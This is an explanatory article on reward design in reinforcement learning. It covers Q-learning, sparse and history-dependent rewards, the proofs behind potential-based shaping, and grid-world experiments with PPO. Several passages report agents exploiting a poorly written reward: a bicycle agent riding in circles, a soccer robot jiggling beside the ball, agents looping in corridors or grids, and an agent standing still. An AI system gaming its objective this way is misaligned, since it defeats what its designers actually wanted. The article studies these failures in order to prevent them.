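# Reward Shaping, Programmatic Rewards and Reward Machines in Reinforcement Learning

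## How reinforcement learning uses a reward, and why rewards are hard to write

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by trying actions in an environment and receiving numbers called rewards. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the training of large language models among the method's successes.

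Someone has to write the reward function, the rule that produces the numerical rewards. Designers can put what they know about a task into this function in several ways, all of which use the same basic reinforcement learning setup. They can add extra rewards that guide learning (reward shaping), write the function as a structured program, or build a reward machine, a finite-state machine that gives rewards based on what has happened so far.

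### A task as a Markov decision process

A simple example is the office gridworld in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a floor plan divided into cells where the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. The agent picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee machine, picks up mail at the mail point, and delivers what it carries by stepping into the office. Some cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The most relevant task here is to bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. The agent gets a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 on every other step, and the attempt (an episode) ends when it delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration. Researchers still test on this gridworld. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses it for tasks ranging from the coffee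 delivery to a patrol of four marked locations followed by visits to the mail point, the coffee machine and the office.

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a, s′);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

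Parac and colleagues describe a version of the office with a grid of 12 cells by 9, so there are 108 states if the state is just the agent's position. The agent has four actions, and a move always succeeds unless a wall is in the way. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. To compare policies one needs a single score, and that score is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on with each one shrunk for delay:

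G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and a delivery on the twentieth is worth about 0.14. The coffee reward itself does not depend on speed, so the preference for short routes comes entirely from the discount.

The agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that has the correct Q-values of the best policy does not need to plan ahead, because it can simply take the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

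### Learning the numbers

Q-learning estimates these values from experience. It keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and after each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s′ is the state the agent reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward its target. The target is the reward r just received plus the highest discounted value estimated for any next action. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r alone.

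In a simplified example without the coffee, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office, which Parac and colleagues put at (4, 4). The agent starts at (3, 6), goes right to (4, 6), then down to (4, 5), then down into the office, and repeats this route in every episode. All entries start at 0. The example uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do in their gridworld experiments.

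In the first episode, the first two moves change no entries, since their rewards are 0 and they lead to cells whose entries are 0. The last move has target 1, so its entry becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. In the second episode, the move down from (4, 6) leads to a cell whose best entry is now 0.5, so the move's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and its entry rises to 0.225.

| Move | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | In the limit |
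|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from (3, 6) | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.81 |
| Down from (4, 6) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Down from (4, 5) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

The effect of the reward spreads backwards by one cell per episode. An agent that only repeated this route would never discover whether a better one exists, so Q-learning usually adds some randomness to the agent's choice of actions. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε (0.1 in the same experiments) and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. With a table, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and, where outcomes are random, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

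Because the Q-learning update takes a maximum, its target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, even when the agent actually takes a random one. Q-learning therefore estimates the values of one policy from steps that a different policy produced. This is called off-policy learning, and several later methods depend on it. The steps can come from an older version of the agent or from another agent, and the learner can store and reuse them many times. An on-policy method has to collect new steps with the policy it is currently improving.

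Tables become impractical when there are too many states to list. Three algorithms that use neural networks instead come up repeatedly in this field. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replaces the table with a network trained off-policy on random samples of stored past steps, but loses the convergence guarantee. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) for problems such as controlling a robot's joints. DDPG is also off-policy, and it adds a second network that outputs the action, because searching a continuous range for the highest-valued action at every step is too slow. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is on-policy and adjusts the policy directly. PPO clips its objective to remove the incentive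 to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (say, 20%) from its old value in one round of updates.

### When the reward almost never comes

When the task includes the coffee again, the agent gets 1 for completing the whole errand and nothing for any part of it. A reward that arrives only at rare events like this is called a sparse reward. Until the first delivery, every target in the update rule is 0 + 0.9 × 0, so every entry stays at 0. The agent has no basis for preferring one move to another and moves at random. The chance that ten random moves follow one particular ten-step route is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. The chance of a delivery is higher because many other routes also end in one, but the agent has to pass a coffee machine first, and one step onto a decoration ends the attempt.

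On a small grid, a simple remedy is to start with high value estimates. Toro Icarte and colleagues start every entry at 2, which is more reward than any policy can get in the coffee task. The first time the agent tries a move that gives no reward, that move's entry drops to 1.9. The untried moves now have higher values, so the agent tries them and gradually explores the map.

Learning is harder in bigger problems. The same study included a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints, which receives a reward of 1000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty at every step for using force. After 30 million steps of training with DDPG, which took more than three days, the robot's policy was still no better than random. The robot did not complete laps by accident often enough to learn from them. Missing information about the task was not the cause, since the input to DDPG included the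 stage of the lap that the robot had reached.

### When the reward depends on the past

The coffee task has another problem, which more exploration cannot fix. Parac and colleagues describe an agent that starts at (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and then walks down twice into the office, earning a reward of 1. An agent that walks straight down from (4, 6) makes the same last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but it has no coffee and should earn 0. A reward function r(s, a, s′) whose states are positions must return the same number in both cases, so it will be wrong for one of the two agents.

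A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the latest state, action and next state. It is non-Markovian if it depends on the history. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of opening the freezer door, taking something out, and closing the door again. Closing the door deserves a reward only if the other two steps came first.

The policy has the same problem. In cell (4, 6), the correct move is left for an agent without coffee and down for an agent with it, but a policy that takes only the position as input cannot distinguish the two cases. Camacho and colleagues therefore use a non-Markovian reward decision process, which keeps the states, actions and probabilities of an MDP but has a reward function that maps a whole history to a number. The policy must then also map histories to actions. The number of possible histories is unlimited, so a table cannot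 have one row for each.

Still, whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the designer counts as part of the state. Adding a yes-or-no entry for "has coffee" doubles the 108 states to 216. The two agents are then in different states when they make their last move, so an ordinary reward function can reward one and not the other. The decorations need no entry because a breakage ends the episode, so nothing is broken while the agent is still moving. If episodes continued after a breakage, the designer would need another entry and 432 states. The main difficulty is working out, for each task, which facts about the past matter. A reward machine is a systematic way of doing this.

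Camacho and colleagues also note that rewards are hard to write when the state is a camera image, because a programmer cannot look up a fact such as "the agent has coffee" in the image. Someone has to build a detector for it first, and the reward can be no more reliable than the detector.

### Goal, guidance and constraint

A designer who writes a reward usually wants it to do several things. It should express the goal, such as delivering coffee. It may also give guidance toward the goal, such as a small reward for picking up the coffee, which is called a shaping reward. And it may include constraints, which are rules about what the agent must or must not do, such as leaving the decorations alone. Only the goal is naturally a quantity to maximise. Guidance is meant to speed up learning, ideally without changing which policy is best, and constraints should hold no matter how much reward the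 agent could gain by breaking them.

The agent, however, receives only one number per step, and all of this has to be expressed through that number. Even the plain coffee reward misses a distinction that most people would make. An agent that smashes a decoration on its first move has a return of 0, and so does an agent that stands still forever, though most people would say that only the first has done something wrong.

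Suppose the designer tries to fix this by letting the episode continue after a breakage and subtracting a penalty. The clean route to delivery takes ten steps, while a shortcut takes six but crosses a decoration on the third. With γ = 0.9, the clean route is worth 0.39 and the shortcut is worth 0.59 minus 0.81 times the penalty. Any penalty below about 0.25 therefore makes breaking the decoration the optimal policy, and Q-learning will find it. The threshold would be different on another floor plan, and the designer can't calculate it without already knowing the routes. The cheetah robot's reward has a similar trade-off between the 1000 per lap and the penalty for force, but it is harmless there because using a bit more force to run faster is reasonable.

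### The reward is somebody's code

Reinforcement learning conventionally treats the environment as unknown, so the agent has to discover both the transition probabilities and the rewards by acting. This is sensible for the transition probabilities, since often nobody can write them down. But Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that an agent does not perceive reward in the world the way it might perceive a wall. For physical robots as well as simulations, "someone must program those reward functions". Yet the agent usually receives the function as a black box. It can query the function for the reward in the current situation, but it cannot see the structure that the programmer had in mind.

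The coffee task shows what a learner misses when it can't see the reward function's code. Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee and gets a reward of 0. A learner that sees only the reward can conclude only that this walk earned nothing. But the code checks for coffee, so a learner that can read it can work out that the same walk would have earned 1 if the agent had fetched coffee first, and can thus learn how to deliver the coffee before it has ever fetched any.

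That argument seems hard to dispute when a person wrote the reward as explicit rules. It is less useful when the reward comes from a neural network trained on people's ratings, as is common with language models. The learner could in principle inspect the network's code too, but it would find no readable conditions to exploit.

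## Reward shaping and the proof that potentials leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but computes its target from the next action the agent takes instead of the best one. An untrained agent almost never reaches the goal, so in their first experiments they added a shaping reward for riding toward the goal, with no penalty for riding away from it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a passage from their paper reporting that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap earned a net bonus because the agent was rewarded while heading toward the goal and not penalized while heading back.

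The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since circling earned more under the reward it was given. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a similar case in which a robot soccer player receives a bonus for getting the ball. The robot vibrates next to the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score.

A corridor small enough to work out by hand has the same problem. It consists of three cells, s0, s1 and s2, followed by the goal. The agent starts at s0 and can step forward or back. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and γ = 0.9. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.4 for every forward step. Walking straight to the goal then earns

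0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × (0.4 + 1) = 1.89

Stepping back and forth between s0 and s1 forever earns the bonus on every second step:

0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.81² × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.11

Looping therefore gives a higher return than finishing. The agent can get an even higher return, 2.29, by first walking to s1 and then looping between s1 and s2.

With a bonus below about 0.27, walking to the goal is the best policy again. But that threshold depends on the discount factor, and with γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.02. Klassen's slides include a version with no discounting, in which each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and moving forward adds a bonus of 3. Each round trip then adds 1 to the total reward, so enough round trips outweigh any reward at the goal.

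Another idea is to give each bonus only once per episode. That stops the looping, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best. For example, a bonus for visiting a landmark may make a detour the best choice when it wouldn't be under the task reward alone.

### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids the problem. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how good the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

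F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a positive shaping reward when it moves to a state with a sufficiently higher potential, and a negative one when it moves back. The bicycle reward had no such penalty. The state can include more than a position. For instance, Parac and colleagues define Φ over the states of a reward machine.

The proof that F leaves the best policy unchanged takes only a few lines. Suppose the agent visits the states s0, s1, s2 and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

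[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The γΦ(s1) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s1) that the second bracket contributes, the γ²Φ(s2) in the second cancels its counterpart in the third, and so on. A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s0)

If the process continues forever, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return by exactly −Φ(s0). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the path.

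The same sum can begin at any later state, which gives a relation between the Q-values with and without shaping:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same number, so the best action remains the best. Klassen notes that the same shift applies under every policy, including suboptimal ones. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the optimum with shaping therefore falls 0.01 short of it in the original task. This matters because training rarely ends at an exactly optimal policy.

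The proof holds for any transition probabilities and any task reward. The designer therefore doesn't need to know either, and even a bad guess for Φ leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Some potentials reward an agent for standing still, which looks alarming but doesn't change the best policy. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 0.9. An agent that stands still ten cells away gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step. With discounting, these rewards add up to 10, which is −Φ(s0), and every other policy also gets 10 from the shaping. An agent that walks to the goal gets the task reward as well.

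The factor γ in the formula is essential when the task has discounting, but Parr mentions that people sometimes leave it out. Without it, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a round trip between two cells whose potentials differ by d gains d on the way out and loses only 0.9d on the way back, so the agent again gains reward by looping.

### Why terminal states need potential zero

Episodes end in most practical tasks, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return instead of shrinking to zero. Its value depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence. Setting Φ to zero in every terminal state removes this term. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this rule to Grześ (2017) and describes it as the only requirement on Φ when episodes are finite.

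*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an intuitive reason. On each step, shaping adds the potential of the state the agent enters to its reward, then subtracts that potential on the next step. Any potential added on the last step is never subtracted, because no step follows.

In the office task, for example, the clean route has a return of 0.39, and the shortcut reaches a decoration on its third step. Suppose the designer bases each cell's potential on its closeness to the office and sets the office's own potential to zero because it is terminal, but forgets that the decoration is also terminal. Breaking the decoration then leaves 0.9³ × Φ(decoration) in the return. If that potential is above about 0.53, the agent gets a higher return by breaking the decoration than by delivering the coffee. If a step limit ends episodes, the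 rule also applies to whatever ordinary state the agent is in when time runs out.

A nonzero potential at a terminal state is harmless in only one case, when the task has no discounting and a single terminal state that every policy eventually reaches. The potential then adds the same constant to every policy's return.

### The corridor with a good potential

In the corridor, the optimal values of s0, s1 and s2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the designer uses these values as the potentials and sets the goal's potential to 0.

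| Move | Shaping reward | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 to s2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 | 0 |
| s1 back to s0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | 0 | −0.171 |
| s2 back to s1 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |

Every forward step earns 0 and every backward step earns a negative reward, so the agent no longer has to wait for the goal reward to spread back through its value table before a wrong move is penalized. An agent that maximized only its next reward would walk straight to the goal.

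A designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need reinforcement learning, so the practical advice is to approximate them. One test problem in Klassen's slides is a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and each move succeeds with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal advances roughly 0.8 cells per step on average, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential estimates the remaining time from the number of flags left.

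A guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy does not determine how quickly the agent finds it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

### Why no other fixed bonus is safe in every task

The theorem of Ng and colleagues also has a converse, which shows that potentials are necessary. For any set of states, set of actions and discount factor, if a shaping reward F(s, a, s′) cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem in this form. For tasks without discounting, it adds that the formula need not hold for moves out of the terminal state, and that the transition probabilities must be proper, meaning that every policy eventually reaches that state.

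The idea of the proof is easiest to follow in the version by Jenner and colleagues, for γ below 1 and bounded rewards. Suppose first that, from any given state, every possible future collects the same discounted total of F. Call that total −Φ(s). A future that begins with a move to s′ collects F(s, a, s′) now and γ times −Φ(s′) afterwards, so

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging this gives the potential formula. So if F does not have that form, two futures from the same state must collect different totals of F, say with a difference of d. We can then build a task in which the agent chooses between these two futures and the task reward is d/2 higher for the one with less F. That future is best without shaping, but adding F makes the other one better by d/2.

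The corridor with the plain bonus is a task of this kind. The endless loop between s0 and s1 collects 2.11 in bonuses, while the walk to the goal collects 1.08. The task reward, worth 0.81 from s0, is too small to make up the difference.

The necessity result applies to shaping rewards that must be safe for any transition probabilities and any task reward. In a particular task, a bonus that is not derived from a potential can still leave the best policy unchanged, as a bonus of 0.2 per forward step does in the corridor. Ng and colleagues state this exception in their abstract, which says that other transformations may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

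Jenner and colleagues show that potentials are still the only safe choice when the designer knows which transitions are impossible, for instance that an agent on a grid can't jump diagonally or teleport. This holds if the remaining possibilities include tasks in which the agent can control which of the possible next states it reaches. A designer who knows a task fully has more choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to a reward that preserve that task's optimal policies, and these go beyond potential shaping. But to use the additional changes, the designer needs information that the agent was supposed to learn.

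### Shaping as a better starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for Q-learning, potential-based shaping does the same thing as a different choice of starting values. He compares two learners that go through the same sequence of steps. One receives the shaping reward and starts with some table of Q-values. The other receives only the task reward, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The correction that the first learner makes after a step is α times

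r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

For the second learner, Φ(s′) is inside the maximum and Φ(s) is inside the old entry, which gives the same expression. The two tables therefore change by the same amounts at every update, so they always differ by Φ(s).

In the corridor with α = 0.5, suppose both learners step back from s1 to s0. The shaped learner's entry for that move falls from 0 to −0.0855, and the other learner's falls from 0.9 to 0.8145. Both now value that move less than stepping forward, by the same margin. The greedy rule, ε-greedy and the softmax rule (which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities) depend only on differences between the entries in a state, so both learners choose their next actions with the same probabilities.

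Starting every entry at 2 in the coffee task was therefore equivalent to shaping with a potential of 2 in every state except terminal ones. With γ = 0.9, each step that doesn't end the episode gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, so a fruitless move loses value, as it did with the high starting values. The potential is 0 in terminal states, as the earlier rule requires, because the target for an episode's last step has no next entry that could contain a Φ.

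The equivalence also explains why a bad potential does no permanent harm to such a learner. It acts as a bad first guess that experience gradually overwrites, though this can take a long time. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the starting values are below the true ones, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, high starting values keep that growth polynomial.

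For tabular tasks, he recommends setting the starting values directly instead of using a shaping reward. The proof covers Q-learning, and he extends the result to Sarsa and related methods. For continuous states, he thinks shaping may still help, because a designer can use any function of the state as a potential even when the agent's own representation of the state is limited.

### Potentials that change during training

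The original theorem assumes that Φ is fixed, but designers often want to update it as the agent's value estimates improve or new advice arrives. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose guidance can change during training.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward is

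F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t + 1 the time at which it arrives in s′. The timing is what makes the sum telescope. Suppose the agent enters a cell when its potential is 0.5, and an update raises that potential to 0.8 before the agent leaves. The charge for leaving must still use 0.5. If the program looks up the new value instead, the charge no longer cancels the earlier payment, and the difference stays in the return. The potentials must also remain bounded, and terminal states must still have potential zero.

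Modern systems can easily violate these conditions by accident. DQN, for example, learns from stored steps that may date from a much earlier version of Φ. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee holds only under certain conditions when a system uses stored experience, learned value estimates or rescaled rewards.

### The attempt to use any advice at all

Advice about actions, such as "go right or down" in a grid whose goal is in the bottom right corner, can be hard to express as a potential over states. But potentials can depend on actions too. The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action, and the sum telescopes as before. The Q-values now shift by Φ(s, a), which differs between the actions in a state, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions to recover the original best policy.

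Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any advice into this form. The adviser writes an ordinary reward function, for example 1 for moving right or down and 0 otherwise. While the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a second table, Φ, which estimates the future total of the negated advice reward. Once Φ has settled, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice reward on average. They claimed that if Φ starts at zero, there is nothing to add back, so the agent can follow its shaped Q-values and still learn the original best policy.

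The necessity theorem gives a reason to doubt this. An agent in that position maximises the task reward plus an arbitrary bonus, and no such bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in every task.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues including Harutyunyan, identified the mistake. The shaping rewards from time t onwards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), which uses the potential at time t, not to the initial −Φ₀(s, a). Starting Φ at zero therefore removes the bias only for the first action. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) likewise notes that the conversion keeps the first action of a trajectory optimal, but later actions may not be.

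Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best policy, and more exploration did not fix it. When the agent added the current Φ back, it found the best policy despite the bad advice. With good advice, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative for the recommended actions, so the value the agent adds back is more negative than the values that shaped its earlier rewards. This discourages the agent from taking the recommended actions.

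Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and when it acts greedily it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 in equal steps, one per episode. After that, the advice no longer affects the agent's actions, so the agent converges to the best policy if the base algorithm does and enough training remains. The method sped up learning in their tests with good advice. One weakness is that they chose how quickly ξ fell based on the quality of the advice, which a user may not know. On the small grid, ξ fell to 0 over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one.

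### Shaping that may depend on the action

Researchers studying intrinsic motivation give agents bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations, and they also face the problem of converting these bonuses into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The bonuses depend on everything the agent has seen in training, so they are non-Markovian. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proposed a conversion that lets the agent collect the bonuses during an episode and takes them all back on the last step.

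The conversion worked on small problems, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it failed on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. The agent learned to stand still and never scored. Because of discounting, the final adjustment that cancels the earlier bonuses has to be much larger than they are. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, it can be about 10¹⁹ times as large.

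Forbes and colleagues start from the requirement that the task's optimal actions stay optimal and the others stay worse. This is weaker than what a potential guarantees, which is that the shaping total is the same whatever the agent does. For example, adding a second copy of the task reward meets the weaker requirement, although the total bonus then depends heavily on what the agent does. This doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues, because their theorem is about a bonus fixed in advance, while this one changes with the task reward.

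The method uses a critic, a network that estimates values, with separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Suppose that in some state the current policy has a task value of 1 and a bonus value of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. An action with a task value of 0.8 and a bonus value of 1 would total 1.8, more than the policy, although it is worse for the task. The method reduces its bonus by slightly more than 0.3, bringing the total just below 1.5. An action with a task value of 1.2 and a bonus value of 0.1 would total only 1.3, so the method raises its bonus by 0.2. The method leaves the bonus unchanged unless it would make an action that is worse for the task total more than the policy, or one that is better for the task total less.

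Unlike the telescoping proof, the guarantee assumes that the values are correct and that the learner never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Correct values are the more demanding assumption, because an agent with good estimates of the task values would hardly need a bonus. The critic's estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually.

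On Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of the method scored higher than the earlier methods that preserve the best policy. Explicit shaping did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. The version with the gradual correction was the only one that Forbes and colleagues report as significantly better than the plain novelty bonus, which does not guarantee that the best policy is preserved (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each).

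## What shaping does to learning in practice

The guarantee for potential-based shaping is based on comparing the complete returns of fixed policies, but an agent that is still learning has much less information. PPO, for example, updates its policy using individual rewards, sums of rewards over short stretches of an episode, and a critic's rough value estimates.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar work out how shaping changes the reward of a single step, then measure the effects on PPO agents that have to cross small grids.

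### The reward on a single step

Their potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. It is −1 at the start and rises toward 0 near the goal. The discount factor is 0.99. On any step that doesn't end the episode, the shaping reward has two parts:

F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress. The second, the per-step term, is the reward the agent gets for standing still when potentials are negative, which is 0.01 per step at the start.

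Discounting makes these per-step rewards harmless over a whole episode. Suppose one agent reaches the goal in 20 steps and another waits at the start until the time limit of 324 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus a deduction for time, or 0.94 here. With discounting, the first agent's return is about 1.78 and the second's is 0.96. Without discounting, the returns are 2.05 and 3.24, so the waiting agent scores higher. PPO does discount, but the per-step term still changes the size of the rewards it learns from. Khabibullaev and Dandekar relied on the experiment to find out whether this traps agents in loops.

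A designer can reverse the per-step term by adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. This lowers the reward by c(1 − γ) on ordinary steps and by c on the last step. With c = 1 and a goal 12 moves from the start, standing still never earns a positive reward and is slightly penalized near the goal. But the step into the goal has a shaping reward of −0.92, which nearly cancels the task reward.

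Fatal states are a more serious problem. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be 0, while every ordinary cell has a negative potential. Stepping into lava from a cell s therefore earns a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s). With straight-line distances, this reward is 0.5 halfway to the goal, where the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. Dying is still not optimal, because death and success bring the same discounted total shaping reward and only success brings the task reward. But an agent doesn't experience that difference until it reaches the goal, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted extra deaths early in training.

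The control was a bonus that rewards progress and, like the bicycle reward, does not penalize moving back. Moving to a neighbouring cell and back takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever is worth about 2.0, more than the goal reward.

### 160 training runs on two grids

The experiment used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening divides a 9-by-9 grid. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no task reward. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 patch of its surroundings. The potentials use the full map, but only to compute rewards during training.

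Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials based on straight-line distance with those based on the shortest path around obstacles. They preregistered their main comparisons and trained ten agents per condition for 3 million steps each, 160 runs in total. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which is near 1 if an agent succeeds from early on and 0 if it never does.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Progress bonus |
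|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and no shaping. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential never detectably helped, and on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view it significantly slowed learning (p = 0.002).

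The difference on LavaCrossing comes from whether agents find the opening. Unshaped agents soon learned to avoid lava, and most of their failures after that were timeouts. A closer look at five of these runs with the larger view showed that the agent had not crossed the line of lava in 88% of the timeouts. The shortest path leads through the opening, whereas the straight line can lead to the edge of the lava. On SimpleCrossing, unshaped agents already learned well, so shaping could add little.

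The prediction about deaths held. With the larger view, lava ended 23% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 19%, 43% and 58%. In a simulator these deaths only waste training time, but the same failures would damage a physical robot.

One attempted remedy, lowering the potential of cells next to lava by 0.118, didn't speed up learning, and the death rate was 56%. The one-step analysis suggests why. Lowering a cell's potential makes it less attractive to enter, but raises the reward for stepping from that cell into lava by the same 0.118. It can also discourage the agent from using the opening, which is in the same row as the lava.

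None of the 20 agents trained with the progress bonus learned either task, as the analysis suggested might happen. Their final policies looped in almost every episode. The bonus uses the same straight-line distances as the potential, so the failure comes from its lack of a penalty for moving back.

The loops under proper potential-based shaping are harder to explain. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned and ran out of time in almost every episode. They earned 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward for timing out and only 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal, as expected if the per-step term caused the loops. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar reversed the term by adding 1 to the potential, two of ten agents still never learned, and looping was about as common as before. The shift also weakened the goal signal, as predicted.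 After 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents still succeeded in under 5% of episodes, compared with three before the shift.

So the per-step term can't be the whole explanation, and the cause is unknown. The experiment also didn't support another prediction, that shaping would help more when the agent sees less, but with ten runs per condition and wide intervals, it could have missed a moderate effect.

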